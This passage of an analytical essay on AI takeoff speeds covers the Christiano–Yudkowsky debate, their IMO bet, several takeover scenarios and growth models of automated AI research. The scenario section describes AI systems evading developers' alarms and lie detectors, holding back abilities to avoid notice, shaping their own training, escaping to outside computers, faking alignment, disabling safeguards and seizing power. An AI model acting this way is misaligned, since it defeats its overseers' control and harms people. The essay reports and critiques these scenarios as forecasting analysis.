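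That figure supports Christiano's view that large jumps are unusual, but it is hard to apply to AI. It covers a technology's entire history, while a jump in AI would cause the scenario only if it came near human level. More importantly, AI Impacts measured jumps in years of earlier progress, and most of its trends were slow. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a hundred-year jump would multiply it by about 10³⁰. A five-year jump would multiply it by 32, which could be enough to leave every rival behind. The study provides much less evidence about small jumps in fast-moving fields.

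### Drexler's AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler accepted the loop but thought people had imagined the wrong kind of machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which AI systems are products that perform tasks, such as translating a document or designing a component. Developing AI is also a series of tasks, including choosing what to build, designing and training a system, testing it, deploying it and learning from its use. Developers automate these one at a time, with different tools, and each improvement helps them make the next.

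Drexler called the automation of research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, which could happen without a machine that rewrites itself. The ability to develop new services would itself be a service, so the collection of services could eventually do any task, even if none of them were a general agent pursuing goals of its own. Someone could still build a self-transforming agent, but it would enter a world that already had superintelligent services and would have no great advantage over them.

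Drexler also argued that human oversight need not slow this down. People could guide and monitor the work from outside the central research loop, letting basic research run quickly while examining real-world applications more carefully. He did not think this made AI safe, because the same services could help people build dangerous agents, give criminals and hostile governments new powers, or produce addictive products. He wanted more research on how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

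If Drexler is right, nobody would set off an explosion by accident in one program, because progress would depend on many systems that people had deployed for known purposes. His account is good evidence that the loop doesn't require a seed AI, but it is less convincing as a forecast that developers will avoid general agents. He argued that such agents offer "no compelling value", but a research project involves many interdependent small decisions, and one system that can handle them all may be cheaper to run than a collection of tools coordinated by people. Most of Field and colleagues' interviewees described a path that starts with assistants for separate tasks, as in Drexler's model, but ends with the autonomous AI developers he thought unnecessary.

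### Prototypes and the money around them

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky's favourite examples of a sudden threshold were the Wright Flyer and the first reactor. Both had precursors, but the precursors did none of what the finished machine did. The Wright brothers had built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. Fermi's team had a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction only an hour before it had one that could.

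These are real thresholds in ability, but their effects on the world came later. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the first nonstop Atlantic crossing came 16 years later. The first reactor produced almost no useful power, and the first nuclear weapons came more than two years after it. For Yudkowsky's argument to hold, the first AI system over the threshold must, unlike these inventions, improve itself quickly enough to skip the years of development. Christiano replied that if some prototype could take off in a day, a system that could take off in a month would have existed years earlier and would have taken off first.

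They also disagreed about the effect of investment in AI. Christiano expected spending on AI research, then about $10 billion a year by his estimate, to rise into the trillions. He thought that with so much money and talent in the field, developers would already have made the easy improvements, so one project would be unlikely to get far ahead of the others. He argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, quickly surpassed earlier Go programs because those were written by individual programmers and DeepMind was a large laboratory. Even then, he thought the jump was equal to only a few years of progress.

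Yudkowsky answered that a field can attract a lot of money while very few people work on its crucial part. Many companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of similar size with comparable hardware was trying to build anything like it. Likewise, the Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with total spending on transport. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", useful facts that people could discover but few believe in. Christiano's view rules out a secret about AGI that would let one project spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

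Heavy investment makes such a secret less likely, since more people are looking, but it doesn't rule one out. A lead can also survive in a crowded industry. Christiano predicted in the chat that competitors would erode Nvidia's large mark-up on AI chips and that its shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Over the next few years, Nvidia's shares rose far more than those of the chipmaker TSMC, the comparison he had suggested. But Yudkowsky had made no prediction about this, and a lasting lead in chip sales is much less extreme than one laboratory getting far ahead of the rest of the world.

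### Smooth benchmarks and sudden abilities

Alexander also quotes readers' comments on the published debate. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a program predicts text. Gwern Branwen replied that the score did not show what the models could do, and that nobody could have known in advance that one score would correspond to a toy and a slightly better one to a useful tool. Yudkowsky agreed, and accused gradualists of a "shell game" in which they point to a smooth graph after a surprising ability has appeared.

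A simple calculation shows how a smooth trend can produce an uneven effect. Suppose that an AI makes an error on 5% of the steps in a task, that any error ruins the task, and that the error rate halves every year:

| Year | Error rate per step | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 73% |

The system goes from nearly useless to fairly reliable in about three years, although its error rate stays on trend throughout. A task ten times as long would follow the same course a little over three years later. Since jobs vary widely in length and difficulty, the economy would change more gradually than any one job. This supports Christiano's view of broad effects such as revenue and employment. But if one ability, such as improving AI without human help, matters far more than the rest, it could arrive quite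 abruptly compared with everything else.

Christiano offered to predict gradual change in any measure Yudkowsky cared about, including money, jobs and benchmark scores, and complained that Yudkowsky would not name one. He guessed, for example, that annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would quickly reach a starting level below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. He may have been honestly uncertain, but such a broad forecast meant he could not claim much credit when progress turned out to be jumpy.

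Alexander judged that Christiano had the better case but that people should move somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69% chance that the four-year doubling would come first, about four points lower than before the debate. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one-third.

### The Olympiad bet

The two men eventually found something to disagree about that would be settled before the end of the world. In November 2021 they gave probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms:

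- An AI built before the contest had to reach the gold-medal standard in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%.
- Christiano gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. This would usually be problem 6, or problem 3 when the subjects suggested that it would be harder for a machine. Yudkowsky gave no figure.

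Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation rather than money. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so that outcome would earn him one "bit" of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. There was some confusion over the deadline because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano, in a clarification on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, used the stricter condition that the AI must exist before the contest.

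In July 2025 two companies reached the gold-medal standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limits. The contest's coordinators marked its answers and gave it 35 points out of 42. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement in which OpenAI described testing its model under the same time limits, without tools or internet access. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as DeepMind's, noted that both models had scored 35 and failed only problem 6. Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet on gold. His 4% forecast held up better, since problem 6 normally counts as the hardest under his rule.

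Before the result, Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That change is right only if gold is about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one heading for a gradual takeoff, and it is hard to see why it would be. Progress in mathematics could be much faster than he expected and still be gradual, so the early arrival of an ability is not necessarily evidence of a hard takeoff. Christiano had also acknowledged that investment in theorem proving had been low and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the contest could not test his claim about crowded fields.

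The gold medal result was also less sudden than it appears. In 2024 DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard with 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages and the computation took two to three days. A year later, one model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the time limit. This was very fast progress with a visible precursor, roughly as Christiano's general view implies, though his forecast for this contest was too low. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* had warned that medals are "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do.

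Even at face value, one bit of evidence would lead someone who trusted both men equally to trust Yudkowsky only twice as much as Christiano. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to shift much less, since neither had thought about the question carefully. A bet on economic growth would have tested their disagreement more directly. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10% a year from automation. But four years of 10% growth would raise output by only 46%, well short of a doubling, and Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

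## 2022 to 2025: scenarios told as stories, with and without an accident

In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky only sketched what a fast takeoff might look like. Over the next four years, several writers set out full scenarios, often with fictional companies and dates. They had to specify details that a short argument can leave vague, such as who is watching when the system improves and how they respond.

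In three of these scenarios, a powerful system surprises its developers or the world. In the essayist Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a routine experiment leads to catastrophe in about a week. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, devoted the middle of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about an AI system named Sable. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, which is an argument rather than a story, describes how a "brain in a box in a basement" could still come about.

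In two other scenarios, companies automate AI research on purpose. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. The other is "Take-off", one of five scenarios in *The future of AI* (2025) by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a disaster with no sudden jump and no single cause.

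### What starts the climb

In Gwern's story, a researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook reruns an experiment because a reviewer wants error bars on a paper. The experiment is an evolutionary search that generates many small learning systems, tests them on simulated games and other tasks, and gives more compute to the ones that score best. One of them happens to have a slightly better design, and its gains compound. Gwern doesn't specify the improvement, but suggests it might be one line of code, an accidental bug fix, or an old idea that people gave up on too early.

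That night the system suddenly finds a new way to solve a whole class of tasks and can reason about itself for the first time. Its training data includes stories about Clippy, an AI that takes over the world to increase its own reward. The system notices the resemblance to its own situation and begins to act as Clippy would. Within a day it is running on computers outside the company.

Sable's story also begins with an overnight run. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video based on the book, quotes the main assumptions. Sable has a "parallel scaling law", so it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words, and it produces more than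 a trillion of them overnight. Even if each list were worth only one word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

During the run, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarms, which worked on earlier systems, no longer go off. Sable then influences its own next round of training so that later copies inherit its new aims.

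Scott Alexander objected to this beginning in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He called parallel scaling an unjustified assumption that replaces many competing systems, improving over years, with one system that turns dangerous at a particular moment. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he had a rival scenario to defend. AI in Context's video drops parallel scaling. Its version of Sable is many separate copies of a language model that reasons in words, and the notes suggest that better versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. This change answers the complaint about an invented technology, but not the one about suddenness. A scaled-up language model would have slightly weaker predecessors, and its developers could more easily read its reasoning.

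The scenarios in which people foresee the explosion don't need a lucky discovery. OpenBrain trains its systems to be especially good at AI research because it wants to outpace its American competitors and China, and it hopes to set off an intelligence explosion. The companies in CFG's scenario reason that if they don't automate their research, their competitors will. CFG lists successful self-improvement as an assumption, so the study explores what would follow from it without arguing that it would work. In another scenario, "Plateau", CFG assumes that progress stalls instead.

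### How far a toy might be from superintelligence

Byrnes thinks that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much companies spend on them, and that the danger will come from a more brain-like algorithm. The human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million similar units, and nobody knows how it works. Humans have used the same basic design to learn farming, science and rocketry. The instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning that AI researchers haven't found yet.

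Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. He thinks this would take two years or less in calendar time, and doesn't rule out a single training run doing it within a week. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the work at millions of person-years.

This estimate depends on what counts as impressive. A new method will look like one more academic niche, and attract little attention or money, until it can do something that language models can't, and they can already do a great deal. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes's system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's programs did when they learned Go by playing against themselves. He expects most of the work to go into reaching human level and very little into continuing past it.

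He also expects it to need very little hardware. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Byrnes thinks a thousandth of this would be enough. Ten data-centre chips of a kind common in 2025 could do that in about two months, and he expects training to take less time than that. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build a superintelligence, and governments that monitored only the largest data centres would miss nearly all of them.

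One commenter on the post argued that researchers would have a weak version of the new method first and would combine it with language models to make it useful sooner. That version would probably need a huge data centre, so somebody would automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. The commenter also doubted that a simple idea must be quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but getting from that core to the current systems took many years of research.

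Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separately useful parts. A third replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

Byrnes agreed that the method would work badly before it worked well. But he argued that a system missing an essential part would be unimpressive, so the bad versions might come only a few person-years of work before the superintelligent one. He also doubted that adding imitation would help. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means. A device in her brain that made her repeat it instead would probably make her learn less. The first commenter answered that people do learn by imitation, and that a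 new method could surely make some use of human data even if it didn't copy people directly.

They also disagreed about Go. The commenter estimated that it took 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player. Byrnes suggested that language models are like the older Go programs, which played fairly well, and that the new method is like AlphaGo. The commenter pointed out that if so, language models will automate a lot of human work before the new method arrives. The world would by then be very different from today's, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario of a brain in a basement.

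How hard it is to increase compute 300-fold depends on how much the system uses at the start. A group that trains its first version on ten chips could rent 3,000, but a company that already needs the world's largest data centre would have to wait years for one 300 times the size. So the compute needed for the first useful version may matter more than the number of person-years, and nobody can measure it until the method exists.

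Better language models have two opposite effects on Byrnes's scenario. They make people harder to impress, so a new method could be closer to superintelligence by the time anyone notices it. But they also give companies and governments capable AI of their own, which makes it harder for a small group to overtake everyone. Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine.

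### How long the climb takes

Gwern's story takes place over about a week. The first system trains for a day on hardware equal to about 33,000 ordinary devices. A few days later it has spread to a billion devices and can spare half of them for research. Running that half for a week provides about 107,000 times as much compute as the original experiment. The system also makes some clever discoveries, but much of its speed comes from the extra hardware, so it would improve far more slowly if other people's computers were better defended.

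Sable takes much longer. According to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it tries to improve itself soon after leaving Galvanic's control but faces the same problem as human developers. More training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. It spends the next three years gathering resources, sabotaging rival AI projects and causing a pandemic that makes people dependent on it. It then works out how its own mind functions, rewrites itself and becomes superintelligent.

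The self-improvement loop therefore comes at the end of the story, after people have lost control. They are taken by surprise even though there is no fast takeoff, which is unusual for an accidental scenario. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version. They find it entirely plausible that Sable would have succeeded straight away if Galvanic had simply told it to improve itself.

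*AI 2027* gives the speed as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in a week and a half without it. About half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from more compute, so if compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of *m* speeds up overall progress by a factor of (*m* + 1)/2.

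| Date in the scenario | Most advanced system | Progress multiplier | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Mid-2027 | Agent-3, followed by Agent-4 | 10 | 5.5 |

The figure for mid-2027 comes from a summary of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

These multipliers are small compared with the amount of labour behind them. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because more programming soon brings diminishing returns and experiments still take time. *AI 2027* describes the factor of four in its notes as an uncertain best guess and gives the reasoning in a separate growth model.

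A high multiplier also can't last indefinitely. Suppose the cost of training a given system halves every year and the multiplier jumps to 100. The cost will then halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI researchers will run out after about 18 to 37 days.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything over the course of 2027. AI 2027 estimates that this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between about ten weeks and five years. The scenario is set in 2027 because its team thought that was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

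Byrnes also expects a quick takeoff, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks that once researchers have the right method, improving it will be easy. In *AI 2027*, to use the terms of Bostrom's equation, the difficulty of improving AI rises steeply, but the effort put into it rises even more steeply.

AI improves more slowly in CFG's scenario. By mid-2026 it has doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but overall innovation is only 1.5 times as fast because companies don't have enough compute to test all their ideas. The leading company, FrontierAI, announces AGI at the end of 2027. It and its Chinese rival, UnboundAI, have nearly automated their research by summer 2028, and superintelligent agents are on sale by January 2029. Takeoff lasts about a year, but it is gradual enough to give warning, since weaker systems have already transformed office work. Hobbhahn allows six months to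 three years for takeoff and explicitly rules out a jump in a day.

### What the developers know

The researcher in Gwern's story doesn't know what is happening. He starts the experiment, goes out to the bars of San Francisco, and is asleep at three in the morning when the crucial change happens. Even someone watching the graphs would have seen only a small bump. Over the next few days he celebrates having a paper accepted, argues with people online, and loses money when the system exploits a cryptocurrency.

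Galvanic's staff are more careful. They have trained Sable not to escape, set up alarms, and given it no direct internet access. But in the morning they see only that it has solved a few of the problems. In the story, Sable could also have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but it held back to avoid attention. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that the story is meant to show how an AI could slip past real precautions, and predicts that some companies will be much more reckless.

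OpenBrain and FrontierAI know that they are in an intelligence explosion, but don't know what goals their systems have. Agent-3 sometimes invents data. Honesty training makes this rarer, but OpenBrain can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. At FrontierAI, a few researchers become uneasy because their systems behave too perfectly. The company has lie detectors, but it calibrated them on older systems that may have been deceptive too. Executives dismiss the concern, and the careers of the researchers who raise it suffer.

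So people in the foreseen scenarios are also surprised, but by the systems' goals rather than their abilities. The difference matters because a company that knows its systems are improving quickly has months to test them, slow down or ask for help. Alexander thinks this is partly why Yudkowsky and Soares preferred a more sudden story, although he suspects they believe companies would waste the extra time anyway.

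In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, hardly anything comes as a surprise, because developers regularly catch their systems deceiving people or trying to switch off safeguards. They keep using them because the systems are very useful, each incident is fairly minor, and a competitor is never more than a few months behind.

### What everyone else knows

The world in Gwern's story has taken some precautions. After an earlier accident, anyone planning a training run above a certain size must give a month's notice and get approval from an ethics board. The fatal experiment is below the limit, and the researcher is glad, because waiting for approval would have made him miss his deadline. A government laboratory also has a powerful AI system that detects the danger and urges its overseers to act, but they lack the authority and spend their remaining time checking whether it is a false alarm. Both precautions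 fail in believable ways, which makes this one of the better parts of the story.

In *AI 2027*, the public knows much more about AI in general than about the most advanced systems. By the end of 2026, AI has thrown the market for junior programmers into turmoil, and 10,000 people have protested in Washington. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 employees and 50 officials know what it can do. China steals the system in February. OpenBrain's secrecy therefore does much more to keep the public uninformed than to protect its lead over its rivals.

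The secrecy gets worse as the systems improve. According to the notes, the systems are best at AI research, and OpenBrain treats this ability as a reason to keep them private. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes how this could lead to a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world, with consumer products that may not be very good. To anyone outside the company, this would look much like the accidental version.

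In CFG's scenario, the public learns in stages how capable AI has become. At the end of 2027, people are amazed by FrontierAI's first supposed AGI, which anyone can download, but the company's private systems are already five months ahead. FrontierAI releases its best system, Pantheon, in November 2028, and UnboundAI responds two months later. In 2029 unemployment rises, governments struggle to find a policy, and terrorists nearly cause a catastrophe with AI's help. Huge protests follow. By 2030 AI runs entire organisations, and the people nominally in charge mostly approve its recommendations.

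CFG then gives two endings. In "The cognitive revolution", the systems are mostly benevolent, though some have developed interests of their own. They make people healthier and much richer, and by 2032 humanity is deliberately slowing down to decide what kind of future it wants. In "Loss of control", most of the systems have only been pretending to share human goals. They seize power in early 2032 and build a joint successor. By 2196 the remaining 220 million people live comfortably in enclaves they can't leave.

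In CFG's scenario, the events up to early 2030 are the same in both endings. Nobody living through them could tell which ending was coming, because the difference lies in the AI's goals. The scenario illustrates well how people could see almost everything that AI does and still be unable to observe its goals, which are the most important fact about it.

In Hobbhahn's scenario, the public is also well aware of AI, but society is still unprepared for it. Only company employees and a few people in government and the military can influence it. Most people dislike AI, but it isn't their main political concern. Politicians worry about jobs and economic growth, and each company or country can blame another for the race.

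### What a story can show

| Scenario | What starts the climb | Time from start to superintelligence | Least supported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | A lucky change in a routine experiment | About a week | A small system suddenly overtakes all others |
| Sable | An overnight test of a new technique | Three years | Extra chips make one system dangerous overnight |
| Byrnes | A new, brain-like learning method | Two years or less from the first impressive result | Almost no work remains after that result |
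| *AI 2027* | Deliberate automation of AI research | About two years | Research speeds up sharply in 2027 |
| CFG | Deliberate automation of AI research | About three and a half years | Existing methods are enough for self-improvement |
| *Catastrophe through Chaos* | Automation in several companies | Six months to three years from transformative AI | Nobody manages to coordinate despite the warnings |

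The weak step in Gwern's story drew several objections. One reader complained that the whole story depends on a sudden leap in general intelligence. Another took the many references to real research seriously but couldn't work out what argument they were meant to support. A commenter on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The Narrative* found it somewhat implausible that one engineer would train such a system before there were many specialised systems of similar size, and thought regulation would have to explain their absence.

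Gwern's stated aim was to help people imagine a hard takeoff using only known effects, and the story does this well. It is a reasonable answer to someone who can't see how a routine experiment could end in disaster, because it describes a series of events in which each leads to the next.

A possible sequence can still be very unlikely. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is about 35%. At 70% per step, it is under 3%. Extra details make a story more vivid and easier to believe, but less likely to come true exactly as written.

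Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer to this. According to SuperSummary, they present only the ending of Sable's story as a prediction. They compare it to playing a much stronger chess program, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves will be played. This is a fair reply to objections about particular steps in Sable's plan, since a capable system could have found others. It doesn't defend the overnight run, because the comparison only applies once people face a far stronger opponent. If systems improved gradually, people might catch a weaker one misbehaving first.

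*Catastrophe through Chaos* instead lists five dangers that would grow at the same time, any of which could cause a catastrophe: war between countries, misuse of AI, a company that becomes too powerful, a country that becomes too powerful, and AI that nobody controls. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 41%. The real dangers would share causes, such as the race between companies, which would lower the total somewhat. Having several routes to catastrophe makes Hobbhahn's scenario more robust than a single chain of events but harder to test, because almost any disaster would seem to confirm it. He acknowledges that it gives little guidance on what to prevent first.

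Story writers also favour events that are easy to write about. In *Part II*, a list of questions on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they picked their setup because it was plausible and easy to write. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* adds that a story about a more cautious company would have been less realistic and harder to write, since it would need an even more capable AI. A story about one company and one AI is easier to follow than one about six companies and thousands of systems, but that doesn't make it more likely to happen.

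*AI 2027* tried to avoid steering its plot. It was written one period at a time by asking what would happen next, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The result was the "race" ending. The more hopeful "slowdown" ending was written afterwards and proved harder, because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. That difficulty is some evidence of what the writers expected, but it isn't independent evidence that a good outcome is unlikely, since the same people judged what was plausible at every step. The scenario's dates and multipliers are more useful as evidence, because people can compare them with what AI companies later measured.

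## 2023 to 2026: mathematical models of AI that does AI research

*AI 2027* supported its multipliers with a growth model, one of several that researchers built between 2023 and 2026. Bostrom's equation depends on the difficulty of improving AI, a value nobody could look up. The newer models borrow from the economics of innovation, where researchers can at least roughly estimate the unknowns from data such as how many people work in a field and how fast its technology improves.

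### From 20% to 100% of cognitive work

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson thought a fast takeoff was most likely to happen as AI approached human level, so the period he studied ends roughly where takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins.

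In the model, what AI can do depends on the "effective compute" in the largest training run, which is the quality of the software times the computing power a dollar buys times the dollars spent. Doubling the quality of the software therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of the tasks, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible.

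The evidence for that number is loose. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements that big might cross the gap, which would make the gap about 90,000-fold. Comparing brain size with IQ suggests a gap closer to a hundredfold.

He then estimated how quickly the world would cross the gap:

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
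|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with only human investment | 8 |
| Full model, with only human investment | About 12 |
| Full model, with AI also automating research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

Automation shortens takeoff because AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles. Cheap AI could do its half in enormous quantities, but the human half would limit the project's output. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the total gain could not exceed eightfold.

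The median fell from five years to three partly because the simulations used a smaller gap, about 2,000-fold, and partly because in some of them AI research was easier to automate than other work. The simulated time was less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

Automation in this model is gradual, with each increase in effective compute automating a few more tasks. But effective compute grows about tenfold every two years even without help from AI, so a 10,000-fold gap closes quickly. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but very steep.

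The results can also be compared with Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff. Five years before full automation, the median simulated world economy is growing fast enough to double in 8.4 years. Two years before, the figure is 2.4 years, and one year before, it is 0.7. Interpolating between these figures, output completes a four-year doubling some months before it completes a one-year doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as gradual. (The medians come from different simulations, and Davidson warned that the growth rates are too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.)

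Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. He reasoned that by then AI would increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold, and that the first doubling of software quality would take a month or less.

Davidson assumed that the software for training AGI would double in quality every two and a half years, which now looks too cautious because later estimates of the doubling time for language models are mostly under a year. Faster software progress would make takeoff shorter. But the model leaves out the work of gathering training data, and Davidson's own forecast added about 30% to the time for this and other delays.

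### The software-only loop

Davidson thought it more likely than not that software progress after AGI would keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips. The case for this rests on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* were zero, a team of fixed size could improve the software by the same percentage every year.

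When people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, *L* depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *L* with a multiple of *A* gives:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) = *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and every doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If *β* is larger, every doubling takes longer. The ratio between one doubling time and the last is 2^(*β*−*λ*). In each of these cases the first doubling takes three months:

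| *λ* | *β* | Each doubling time, relative to the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 42 months | 125 months | None |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 22 months | 34 months | 45 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 9.9 months | 10.2 months | 10.2 months |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold improvement, and twenty are about a millionfold. The first two cases have nearly the same inputs, but improvement keeps slowing in one and becomes infinite in under four years in the other.

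The literature uses *r* for two quantities. In some papers *r* is the returns ratio, *λ*/*β*, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In Ord's paper it is the whole exponent, 1+*λ*−*β*. Both pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but otherwise they differ. The last case in the table has an *r* of 2 by one definition and 1.5 by the other.

Ord prefers to call this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats the model as a rough lower bound, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

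### Estimating the returns ratio

If people are doing the research and efficiency is growing at a steady rate, the returns ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In 2023, Davidson estimated a ratio of 1.25 for software, using a spending estimate he called shaky. His estimate for chips was about 5, but better chips need new factories.

Davidson and Daniel Eth looked at software in more detail in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected estimates of how long it takes for the computing power needed for a given result to halve:

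- For training image-recognition systems, about 16 months.
- For training translation systems, four to six months.
- For training language models, about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months.
- For running language models, about 3.6 months, though this figure also includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

They settled on six months for language models. They then compared progress in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers, and found that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort. That implies a returns ratio above 1, which means the loop would accelerate.

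I don't think the data support much confidence in either an explosion or a fizzle. Suppose research effort triples every year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If training efficiency doubles every six months, the returns ratio is about 1.3. If it doubles every eight months, the ratio is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. The ends of the confidence interval for the doubling time give ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, so the uncertainty about language-model training alone allows for both outcomes.

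The answer also depends on what counts as effort. AI companies have hired more people and bought far more computing power for experiments. If some of the progress came from the extra experiments, counting only researchers gives them too much credit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count both in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate that efficiency and total research effort have each been growing about threefold a year, which gives a ratio of 1, the threshold.

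Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied the same question in 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that the three found returns to research might be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields.

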